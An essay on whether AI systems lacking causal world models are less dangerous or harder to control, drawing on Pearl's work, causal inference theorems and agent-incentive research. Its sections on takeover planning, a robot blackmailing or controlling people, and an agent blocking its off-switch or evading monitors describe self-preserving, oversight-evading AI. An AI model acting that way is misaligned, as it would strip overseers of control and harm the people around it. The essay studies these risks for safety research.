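# Whether AI without causal world models is less dangerous or harder to control

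## What a causal model is, and what the critique says AI lacks

A causal model represents which things cause which others, so it can be used to compute the effects of an action. A record that pairs falling barometers with coming storms becomes a very small causal model only with the added fact that air pressure moves the needle, and not the other way around. From that fact, a person can work out that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain.

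In 2018 Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for his work on probabilistic reasoning in AI, argued that machine learning lacks models of this kind. He said these systems learn which things occur together but not what causes what. If he is right, the lack of causal models could either lower the risk of catastrophe by limiting what AI can do (the capability reading) or raise it by making AI harder to direct, predict and explain (the control reading).

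Pearl has made remarks that fit both views. He told his co-author Dana Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that he was torn, but that "maybe it's a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid", since people might then be safe from something worse. Five years earlier, in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he warned that people could never communicate meaningfully with a robot that did not share their intuition about cause and effect.

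### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level, association, covers what we can expect given what we see. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if we acted. The highest, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened if we had acted differently.

In The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, an interview, Pearl uses smoking to illustrate all three levels. A researcher who observes patients, some of whom smoke, can estimate how long a heavy smoker will live. This is association, written P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. But if someone forces a man to smoke five packs a day, the record of people who smoke by choice may be a poor guide to his future, because they may differ from him in work, income or health. Pearl writes the probability of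 Y in the forced case as P(Y | do(X = x)). The do-operator, do(X = x), means that something outside the system sets X to x, whatever value X would otherwise have taken.

To illustrate the top level, he imagines being an alert eighty-year-old five-pack smoker and asks whether he would be as alert if he had never smoked. His survival is evidence about his constitution, and a good answer has to apply that evidence to the case where he never smoked.

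A causal graph shows the assumptions that such answers need. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate this in *The Book of Why* with a firing squad. A court order leads a captain to signal soldiers A and B, who then shoot, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. The graph has arrows from the court to the captain, from the captain to each soldier, and from each soldier to the death, but none between the soldiers.

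If an onlooker sees A shoot, she can infer that B shot too, because both obey the same signal. If A shoots on his own initiative, his shot is no evidence that B fired, and B probably didn't. To work out the effect of such an intervention, we follow a mechanical rule on the graph. We erase every arrow that points into the variable, set its value by hand, and leave everything else alone. A counterfactual takes one more step. To find out whether the dead prisoner would have lived if A had not fired, we first infer from his death that the captain signalled. We then keep that fact, erase the arrow into A, and set A to "did not shoot". B still fires on the captain's signal, so the prisoner still dies.

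If a reporter attended a thousand executions, her record of each would show either every event happening or none. She could not work out from those records alone what would happen if one soldier refused.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact definition of a structural causal model. The model consists of the variables of interest, background variables that stand for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over the background variables, and a function for each variable of interest that sets its value from its direct causes and the background variables. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x. Someone who has the whole model can compute the answers at all three levels from it, but in practice hardly anyone does.

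### One table, two opposite prescriptions

In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) draws the two graphs behind the following case, which uses made-up numbers. Of 1,000 patients with a disease, half received a treatment, X, and some have high blood pressure, Z. The outcome is recovery, Y.

| | High blood pressure | Normal blood pressure | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 290 of 500 recover (58%) |
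| Untreated | 30 of 100 recover (30%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) | 350 of 500 recover (70%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated patients, 58 percent compared with 70 percent. Yet treated patients do better both among those with high blood pressure and among those with normal blood pressure. Should a doctor prescribe the treatment?

It depends on where the high blood pressure came from. Suppose first that patients had it before anyone treated them, and that doctors gave the treatment mostly to those who had it. High blood pressure makes recovery less likely, so the treated group started with worse odds, and the raw comparison makes the treatment look worse than it is. To correct for this, we can compare the recovery rate if everyone got the treatment with the rate if no one did, keeping each patient's existing blood pressure the same. Half of all the patients have high blood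 pressure, so the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 with treatment and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55 without it. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points.

Now suppose that the treatment causes the high blood pressure. Then a patient who takes it runs an 80 percent chance of high blood pressure instead of a 20 percent chance, and the damage to recovery is part of what the treatment does. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would hide exactly that damage. The raw figures are now the true effects, 0.58 with treatment and 0.70 without, and the treatment harms, by 12 points. (Both calculations assume that nothing else influences both who gets treated and who recovers.)

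In symbols, the first story calls for

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

while the raw comparison is

$$P(Y \mid X=x) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z \mid X=x)$$

The formulas differ only in how they weight each blood-pressure group. The upper formula uses the group's share of all patients, while the lower uses its share of the patients who got treatment x. Whether swapping one weight for the other corrects an error or introduces one depends on the direction of the arrow between X and Z. The table can't show that direction, because both graphs can produce every number in it. A doctor would need evidence from outside the table, which could come from checking when each patient's blood pressure rose or from running a trial that assigns the treatment by coin toss.

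Measuring more variables does not solve the problem. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades. When the analyst adjusts for age, smokers get lower grades in every age group. When the analyst also adjusts for parents' income, smokers get higher grades again. Without some idea of what causes what, the analyst has no reason to stop at one adjustment rather than the next.

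Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) cites early Covid-19 figures in which Italy had a higher fatality rate than China overall, but China had the higher rate within every age group. Full reversals seem to be uncommon, and the encyclopedia also cites simulations that put their probability at 3 percent or less. But a correlation can badly misstate the size of an effect even when it gets the sign right.

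### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. By their causal hierarchy theorem, data from one level of the ladder almost never settle the questions of a higher level without added assumptions. Here "almost never" means that if a causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that its lower-level facts determine all of its higher-level ones.

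The first level, observation, never fully determines the second, intervention, because for every causal model there is another that generates the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this result as the old rule that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the data contain no correlation that could mislead. It can be illustrated with four equal groups of patients. One takes a drug and recovers, one takes it and dies, one goes without and recovers, and one goes without and dies. Recovery appears unrelated to the drug, and the drug may indeed do nothing. But the same records would appear if everyone in the last group would have lived had they taken it. In that case, giving the drug to everybody would raise the recovery rate from one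 half to three quarters.

A randomized trial would expose the difference, since it supplies data from the second level, but it would still leave questions at the third. If half the patients in each arm recover, the drug might do nothing, or it might save half the people who take it and kill the other half. The family of a patient who took the drug and died could not learn from this result whether the patient would have lived without it.

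A larger dataset or a faster computer doesn't help here, because what is missing is an assumption about how the data came about. People do have such assumptions, and often good ones. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a note against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible; some of the best-known results in their field identify modest assumptions under which lower-level data do yield higher-level answers. The blood-pressure adjustment above is one example.

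The theorem concerns what follows from a body of data, so it can't by itself support a conclusion about a particular AI system. That also requires a premise about what the system learned from, and whether that included anything besides passive observation.

### The critique of 2018 and three things it can mean

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) describes current learning systems as almost entirely statistical, tuning parameters to fit a stream of observations. He concludes that they cannot reason about interventions they have not met before, or about what would have happened otherwise, and therefore cannot be the basis for human-level AI. He told Quanta Magazine that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting."

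In the same interview, Pearl said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. His point was about what kind of method deep learning is, not how much it had achieved. Some researchers had objected that deep learning does more than fit a curve, since its designers work hard to stop it from fitting the data too closely. Pearl replies that the choice of objective makes no difference. A system that optimizes some property of the observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, stays on the lowest level.

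He drew two practical consequences. One is fragility under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which people use it. Coping with the shift requires identifying which mechanisms in the world have changed and which have not, and associations alone are not enough for that. The other is opacity. Pearl and Mackenzie regard both as inevitable in a system on the lowest level. They cite AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, and note that its makers knew that it worked but not why. AlphaGo is a slightly awkward example because it learned partly by playing against itself, and Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the second level.

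People who repeat the critique today do not all mean the same thing by it, and at least three claims go under its name.

The strongest version of the critique is that AI has no causal model at all. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any system that learns exclusively from observational data is provably confined to association, and that virtually all current language models are such systems. The first claim follows from the mathematics, provided nobody has built causal assumptions into the system. The second is open to doubt, because language models learn from text such as medical articles, which, unlike patient records, report experiments and state what causes what. Pearl has revised his own view for models that learn from text.

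A milder claim is that AI borrows its causal model from people. In his Peterman Pod interview, Pearl says that language models summarize accounts of the world that doctors and other authors have already worked out. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reviews a similar argument, known as "causal parrots", that the models repeat causal facts from their training text and do no causal inference of their own. If that is right, a language model should do well where people have already written down the answer and badly when it has to work from raw data on something new.

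Or the claim may be only that AI's causal model is too inaccurate to rely on. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes results in which language models infer causes where there are none. It suggests this happens because writers mark causes with phrases like "lead to" but seldom write that two events were unrelated. Qwen models make the opposite mistake and often fail to infer a cause when the evidence is sufficient. Inaccuracy is a matter of degree, and better training may reduce it. But if the argument that AI has no causal model at all holds, no amount of further training on the same kind of data would give it one. So a model's poor results on a test of causal questions may support the weakest claim without supporting the strongest.

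A world model is any internal representation that predicts how an environment changes. It is a looser notion than a causal model because it need not settle every question of cause and effect. The difference matters for the capability reading because, according to some theorems, sufficiently capable agents must have world models.

### Confusion about the world, confusion about the objective

"The AI has learned a correlation instead of a cause" can describe two quite different faults.

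Confusion about the world means having a wrong model of what actions will do. Pearl's barometer is an everyday example. The equation linking air pressure to the reading works equally well in both directions, so a robot with only the equation might try to change tomorrow's weather by adjusting the barometer. The robot has the same goal as its owner, sunshine, but is mistaken about how to achieve it.

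Confusion about the objective means having learned the wrong goal in training. Suppose a manager praises a new grocery shop assistant, throughout her first months, whenever the shelves are full. She concludes that her job is to keep them full, so when the manufacturer recalls a batch of contaminated soup, she keeps restocking it. She may know perfectly well what the soup does to people. She knows the delivery times, which supplier still has stock, and how to catch the manager on a busy day so that he signs the order without reading it. She has an excellent understanding of cause and effect, but she is using it to pursue the wrong goal.

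The two faults can have the same origin. In each case, two things always went together during learning (pressure and needle, full shelves and a satisfied manager), and the learner picked the wrong one. But the faults need different remedies. A better causal model would stop the robot from bothering with the barometer, while a better causal model of the grocery trade wouldn't correct the assistant, which would use it to get more soup.

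Pearl's 2018 critique is mainly about what a system can work out about the effects of actions. A claim that AI will pursue the wrong things is usually about the system's objective, so proof that the system accurately predicts the consequences of its actions would not refute it.

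## The case that the gap limits capability and so lowers the danger

Pearl complained that ChatGPT was slowing progress toward general AI because money was going to language models instead of what he considers the correct way of doing AI. Mackenzie replied that the delay might be a good thing, since Pearl himself had called general AI something to worry about. Pearl half agreed, calling ChatGPT's stupidity a possible blessing. With society "so intoxicated" with ChatGPT, he said, perhaps nobody would create the "new species" he feared. So he takes comfort both from what ChatGPT can't do and from where the money is going, though funding could shift to other approaches.

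Pearl used to feel safe about AI, he told Mackenzie, because people already take their chances with teenagers, who think faster than their parents, and education mostly works. The comparison stopped reassuring him once he pictured teenagers a hundred million times faster than their parents. A machine like that might decide to dominate the world however well people had programmed it to be responsible, and Pearl points out that *Homo sapiens* wiped out the other human species. (He also worries about dictators and greedy businesses misusing ChatGPT, which is a different danger.)

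Scientists improve a theory by changing one part of it and testing the result. Pearl can imagine machines that do this with their own causal models and choose their own experiments, and he thinks this is how AI will eventually become smarter than scientists. Such a machine could try seizing power as one of its changes, and it might "decide it's fun, and pursue it with vigor."

### Pearl's curious robot

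In his interview with The Peterman Pod, online by July 2026, Pearl makes a similar point with a robot in a crib. A human baby, he says, is born craving control over its surroundings. It bangs its toys until it understands that the green ones make noise and the yellow ones don't, and then it can settle down. It learns this without the internet. The interviewer asked whether a robot that played with toys in the same way and fed the results to a language model wouldn't make discoveries too.

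Pearl said the danger was a robot that can't rest until it controls its environment. People are part of that environment and seem to act outside the robot's control, so it would try to control them. It might turn them into pets or blackmail them with what it knows about their private thoughts.

Designers could leave out the curiosity, but Pearl thinks they would pay for it in intelligence. A monkey wants bananas and doesn't wonder how bananas grow, so when the reward disappears it has no interest in learning more. He believes that AI needs something like the human craving before it can become general. He also sees no obstacle to getting there by combining language models, which are good at finding patterns, with methods for reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals, "with the danger that it presents to us". (A little later he wonders whether an almighty robot might turn out to be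 a benevolent god, and admits that the idea has only just occurred to him.)

On Pearl's account, then, AI would become dangerous if it were given the causal world model it lacks. But his robot has both the ability to work out what its actions do and a desire for control, and a system might have one without the other.

### Why a takeover would need a model of its effects

The capability reading doesn't depend on Pearl's robot. An AI that tried to take power from people would have to carry out a long plan in conditions it had never met. It would have no successful AI takeover to copy, and people who noticed the attempt would try to make conditions even less familiar. To choose between steps it had never tried, the AI would have to predict their results, which requires a model of the effects of its actions. An AI with no such model would blunder early, while the damage was small and people could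 still switch it off.

A long plan can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to work. If a plan has 30 steps and each works 90 percent of the time, the whole plan works about 4 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it works about 74 percent of the time. (This assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that the AI can't recover from a failure.) A modest gain in the accuracy of an AI's predictions could therefore turn a plan that would very likely fail into one that would probably succeed.

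Practice can sometimes replace prediction. Reinforcement learning works this way, and Pearl told Mackenzie that he would put it at "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder. After many games, a chess program can learn that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. But Pearl says it can't infer from this what an untried move would do, or what would happen if it combined two actions it had only tried separately. A chess program can also lose a million games and keep practicing, while an AI that fails at a takeover may not get another try.

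In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Hobbhahn and Seiler argue that AI powerful enough to transform society will plausibly have causal models, because such models guide action better than correlations do and need less data. A full table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables has 1,048,575 independent entries, but if the variables fall into four unconnected groups of five, four small tables with 124 entries in total are enough. And when one mechanism changes, the system only has to relearn that part; global warming, for instance, leaves most of physics unchanged.

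Hobbhahn and Seiler also warn that "Correlations are often sufficient." For example, someone who hears an alarm should be careful whatever set it off, though the best response depends on whether there is a fire or an earthquake. Their reasons suggest that a causal model would be a great help, but the stronger claim that a capable agent must have one rests on theorems.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

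Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They measure how well it copes by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best possible policy. The changes are interventions, which might fix a variable at some value, shift it by a constant amount, or do either with a certain probability.

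They illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. She can't relearn how to treat patients by making random decisions and seeing what happens to them. To do well from the first day, she has to know how the treatment affects the disease and how the disease causes the symptoms.

Their proof recovers this knowledge from the agent's decisions. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the doctor decides whether to send each patient for a scan. She gains 2 points for scanning a patient who has the disease and loses 1 for scanning one who doesn't, so scanning is the better choice when the probability of disease is above one third. We tell her that someone has cured a randomly chosen share q of all the patients, and we raise q until she stops scanning. If she stops at q = 1/3, she is acting as though half the patients had the disease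 to begin with, because two thirds of one half is one third.

Next we ask about a town that has closed a contaminated well. If her decision now changes at q = 1/6, then five sixths of the disease rate must equal one third, so the rate is 40 percent. The points at which her decision changes are alone enough to show that she acts as though closing the well cuts the rate from 50 percent to 40 percent. This is the effect of an intervention, which is on the second level of the ladder. If her decisions are optimal, it is also the true effect.

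The general result has the same form. Let σ stand for a change to the environment, U for the utility, meaning the score the agent is trying to maximize, and δ for the most regret the agent ever has. If its policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

for every change σ in the set, where π* is the best policy, then anyone with access to the policy can reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences the utility. The errors in its probabilities are zero when δ is zero, and for small δ they grow in proportion to it. At higher levels of regret, weak causal links may drop out of the reconstruction. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret.

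"Must have learned" here means that the agent's policy contains the same information as the causal model, so any question that can be answered from the model can also be answered from the policy. The agent need not contain anything that looks like a diagram with arrows.

The theorem rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal for takeovers:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This fits a doctor who reads scans or a program that labels photographs, but a takeover is all about changing the environment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because they think the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.
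- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function. If we didn't know what the doctor gains from a correct scan, we couldn't turn her stopping points into rates of disease.
- The agent copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, including the ones it can't see. No real system has passed such a test. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete model.
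- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, and the environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions. In one such exception, a variable changes how widely the outcomes spread but leaves their average alone, so an agent that only cares about the average can ignore it.

The agent is also told which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so it would need at least the same knowledge if it weren't told.

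The theorem better supports the capability reading when combined with the causal hierarchy theorem. An agent can't cope with every change unless it has the causal model, and it can't learn that model if its training data don't settle which model is right. Richens and Everitt give the example of a system that learns to predict a label from features the label causes. The label could be a disease and the features its symptoms. Records of the two together don't show which causes which. If a hospital starts giving out painkillers, a system that treats the symptoms as the cause will predict that the disease will disappear along with the pain. Data from the hospital after this change might correct the mistake.

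### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

A takeover depends on actions that change the world, which a later theorem covers. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. Each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It receives goals, each of which is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

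The agent has failure rate d if its chance of reaching any goal of up to n sub-goals is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. So if the best possible policy would succeed half the time, an agent with d = 0.2 succeeds at least 40 percent of the time. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that the agent's policy yields an estimate of P that satisfies

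$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-d)}}$$

The method resembles an over-under bet. Suppose we want to know how likely a robot's push is to open a sticky door. We give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press button A and then open the door at most k times in 50 pushes, or press button B and then open it more than k times in 50 pushes. A competent robot presses the button for whichever result is more likely. If it switches from B to A at around k = 35 as we raise k, it is acting as though a push works about 70 percent of the time.

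For P = 0.5, where the error can be largest, the bound gives these figures:

| Largest possible error in P | 51 sub-goals | 201 sub-goals | 2,001 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 0.018 |
| Failure rate 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

As goals get longer, even an agent that usually fails needs an accurate model, which is the capability reading's claim about long plans. But the bound on the model's error is loose for rare events. With 51 sub-goals and a failure rate of 0.2, the model's estimate for an event with a true probability of 1 percent could be zero or 3 percent. An agent could therefore be very competent at ordinary tasks and know little about rare responses, such as what people do when they discover that an AI is plotting against them.

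Richens and colleagues tried the method on simulated agents in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals, at about the rate in the formula. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model, though a world of 20 states is much simpler than the one in which a takeover would happen.

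By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is short-sighted, caring only about what happens immediately after its next action, we can't learn how probable any particular outcome is even from its perfect choices. If it pulls the left lever instead of the right one, we learn at most that the left lever is no worse, which could be true whether that lever works nine times in ten or one time in ten. An agent can therefore be excellent at immediate tasks without a world model, and it is hard to see how an agent that never looks past its next action could plan a takeover.

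### Limits on general agents

Richens and colleagues describe a consequence they call "limits on strong AI". If general agents must have accurate world models, then training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. This is very difficult because the real world is complicated and unpredictable, and data about it are limited and full of hidden common causes. Where no agent can learn how things work in advance, success at long tasks isn't guaranteed. An agent will have to learn some things as it goes, and it can't learn them faster than it can observe the results of its actions.

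This is probably the best support for the claim that an AI without a good model would fail while people could still stop it. An AI that has to provoke a government to learn how it reacts will leave evidence. However, the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that the AI would fail, and some experiments would attract little attention.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its world and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. The new result applies to an agent that randomizes only if its failure rate is below one half, because the proof uses choices between two options, and an agent that fails half the time could be choosing by coin toss. The bound is also weaker. For 101 sub-goals, with P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.2, it allows an error of 0.13,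 compared with 0.079 in the original theorem. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't randomize in a world they fully observe, much simpler goals are enough, each with only two ways to succeed.

Cifuentes calls his result for partly hidden worlds somewhat counterintuitive. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can choose its first action and then act at random, because with unlimited time it will eventually make the required number of attempts. It may reach its goal without knowing that it has done so. It only needs to know which of two results is more likely. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of to the hidden states, it could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the hidden world. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for delays. An AI trying to act before its overseers could stop it would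 be short of time, so we may not learn much about that case from this result.

The model in the 2025 theorem also falls short of a full causal model. Suppose that pressing a button makes a lamp light and a bell ring at the same instant. An agent that knows this can plan with the button without knowing whether the lamp sets off the bell or the bell sets off the lamp. That starts to matter when someone unscrews the bulb. Richens and colleagues show that, in general, coping with changes to the environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment. People trying to stop an AI would be changing its environment, so a takeover against their opposition would seem to need both kinds of knowledge. However, neither theorem covers an agent that changes its world while people are changing it too.

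### When an agent has reason to control its off-switch

The theorems concern what an agent must know to be capable, and a related argument concerns what it has reason to do. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal graphs that include the agent's decision and its reward to find the variables that the agent could use as a means to its reward. The agent has reason to control a variable only if its decision can affect that variable and the variable can affect its reward, which the graph shows as a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the reward.

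Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It can get more clicks by showing people what already interests them, as its designers intend. But posts also affect opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so it could instead show people polarizing material until their clicks became easier to predict. To isolate the effect of opinions, we can imagine a user who sees the usual posts but has the opinions that a different set of posts would have given him. If those opinions make him click more often, then changing his opinions is a way to earn reward.

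An earlier version of the theory defined incentives too broadly. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues wanted to identify, among other things, when an agent has an incentive to take control of the mechanism that rewards it. Their definition counted anything the agent would gain from manipulating, whether or not it could. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) corrected this by excluding what the agent can't feasibly achieve. A solar-powered robot would gain from controlling the weather but can't, so under the newer definition it has no incentive to do so.

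An off-switch fits the same test. A warehouse robot that gets a point for every parcel it sorts earns nothing while it is off, so the switch affects its reward. If the robot can also stack boxes in front of the switch, its decisions affect whether anyone can reach the switch, which completes the path from its decisions to its reward. On the capability reading, a robot with no model of this path can't plan to block the switch in order to keep earning points.

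But it might stack the boxes there anyway. Suppose that in training it sometimes left boxes in front of the switch by accident, and scored more when it did because nobody could turn it off. Reinforcement learning would then make it more likely to leave boxes there. Everitt and colleagues use their graphs to predict the behaviour of systems trained to maximize a reward, and training can lead a system to follow a path in the graph that the system itself doesn't represent. So the lack of a model only protects people from schemes that a system can't stumble on in training. A complete takeover is presumably one of these, since it can't happen by accident repeatedly. But a system could stumble on ways to block a switch or get around a monitor if its training environment contains switches and monitors.

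### Where the case is weak

The theorems show that an AI without a causal model would do badly under at least one change, or at one goal, out of a very large set. They don't show that this failure would come early or affect the dangerous task, so the AI might become dangerous before it failed. The theorems limit general competence, but some kinds of harm may need only a narrow skill. A burglar who has practised on one make of safe can open it without a general theory of locks, even if he can't open most others.

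An AI might also borrow the knowledge it needs from people, as Pearl thinks language models do. If a plan depends on how banks check identities or how power stations handle faults, it would do the same harm whether the AI worked this out or read it in a manual. Borrowed knowledge would be insufficient only where the plan goes beyond what people have written. A takeover probably would go beyond it at some point, though perhaps not in most of its steps.

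A bigger difficulty is that the theorems also make general capability evidence of a causal model. If a sufficiently capable agent must have such a model, then an agent that has coped with many new situations and completed many long tasks probably has one already, however it was trained. Someone who is sure that AI has no causal model can still conclude that it isn't generally capable, but that reassurance weakens with each new ability AI displays. It would be a mistake to keep citing the missing model as protection once AI has shown those abilities.

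Nor do the theorems leave room for an AI that is generally useful but lacks the knowledge for harmful plans. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model of an environment is enough to find the best policy for any goal in that environment, without further data. Richens and colleagues make the same point about world models, and add that an agent may acquire one by learning a fairly small set of simple tasks. A company that trains an AI to run its supply chain for a year is therefore also giving it much of the knowledge it would need to sabotage that supply chain. Whether it would do so depends on its objective, about which the theorems say nothing. They don't even show that the agent uses its model to plan, only that its policy contains the information. (This also means that people might extract the model and inspect it.)

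### Understanding without goals

If one model can serve any goal, then perhaps the danger comes from the goal. The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio is among those who have drawn this conclusion. Richens and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Bengio and others as one of several that would avoid the risks of agents by building passive oracles instead. These are essentially world models that answer questions. Such a system would understand what causes what, perhaps better than any person, but it wouldn't try to bring anything about.

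On the capability reading, AI is safer because of what it doesn't understand. Bengio proposes giving AI that understanding without the desire to use it. Such an AI would be like a baby in Pearl's crib that knows which toys make noise but has no urge to control anyone. Pearl would probably doubt that such a baby could exist, because he thinks the urge makes it learn. But his argument is about how a mind comes to understand the world by itself, whereas an oracle might learn from experiments that people chose and carried out.

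The harder problem is that once the oracle exists, anyone who has its accurate causal model can turn it into an agent by adding a goal and a program that searches for the best way to reach it. This might take relatively little work, since the difficult part, the causal model, is already built. The oracle's safety would then depend on who had access to it and whether all of them used it only to answer questions.

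## The case that the gap makes AI pursue the wrong things

Developers seldom write an AI's goal into it directly. They train it on examples or rewards, and it ends up pursuing whatever worked in training. On the view that AI without causal world models is harder to control, a system that learns from correlations may therefore pursue something that merely accompanied what people wanted.

### How a learner comes to rely on the wrong feature

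Suppose a farmer trains a program to open a gate for the vet. The vet's van is yellow and has a badge on the door, and no other vehicle in the training pictures has either. The farmer wants the gate to open for the badge. But a program that relies on the colour makes no mistakes in training, so nothing in training makes it use the badge instead.

The program comes to rely more on whichever feature is easier to use. Suppose it multiplies the strength of each feature by a weight, adds the results, and opens the gate if the total is above 0.5. Yellow covers much more of the picture than the badge does, so we give yellow a strength of 2 and the badge a strength of 1. Training starts with both weights at zero and raises them until the van's total is 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, raises each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so the weight on yellow grows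 twice as fast. The weights end at 0.4 for yellow and 0.2 for the badge, so yellow contributes 0.8 to the van's total and the badge contributes 0.2.

The gate works correctly as long as each vehicle has both features or neither. But a yellow school bus scores 0.8, so the gate opens, and when the vet arrives in a borrowed grey van with her badge on the door, the van scores 0.2 and the gate stays shut. A few training pictures of school buses labelled "keep shut" would have prevented both errors by driving the weight on yellow to 0 and the weight on the badge to 1, whereas more pictures of the yellow van would not have helped.

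This is causal confusion, in which the program relies on a feature that accompanies the right outcome in training but doesn't cause it. As in the causal hierarchy theorem, the data can't distinguish between two rules for opening a gate that agree on every training picture but disagree about the bus.

### Imitators that did worse with more information

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine a program that learns to drive by copying a human driver, using a view of the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recorded driving almost perfectly but drives badly on its own, because the light only comes on once the car is already braking.

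De Haan and colleagues illustrated the problem with cars but tested it on two standard control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical neural networks on the same expert demonstrations, except that some networks also saw the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks learned to predict the expert's actions with almost no error, even in demonstrations they had not trained on. But when they had to act on their own, the networks with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do equally well or never caught up. In Pong, the network that saw the number played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

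The previous action is a good predictor of the expert's next one because experts tend to carry on with what they are doing. A Pong player who is moving the paddle up is usually still moving it up a moment later. But once the network takes over, the previous action is its own. If it wrongly keeps the paddle still, the rule "do the same again" will keep it still. The network causes this distribution shift by playing in the expert's place, even if the game stays the same.

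Testing a trained network on examples it hasn't seen, which is the usual check, can't detect this fault if the expert produced those examples too. De Haan and colleagues cite another team's driving tests in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that knew the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove the car itself, it went only 54 percent as far and had about twice as many collisions, although collision counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. It is less direct evidence than their own experiments, because the other team had not traced the bad driving to causal confusion.

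A car that brakes in response to its own brake light is dangerous to anyone in front of it because it drives badly, not because it is pursuing anything. Its makers would probably discover the fault on the first test drive.

### Taking one's own guesses as evidence

A language model starts out as an imitator too, since the first stage of its training teaches it to continue text that people wrote. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) opens with an invented conversation in which a fast-food AI says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying there are tacos. The AI agrees, but the next time the customer asks, it says cheeseburgers again. The paper traces errors like this to a model that treats its own statements as evidence about the menu.

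The fault appears in a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it treated the expert's choices, it will conclude that the prize must be in box 1.

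Let θ stand for the location of the prize and *a* for the box the model opens. The mistaken calculation is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid A=a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

and the correct one is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(A=a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

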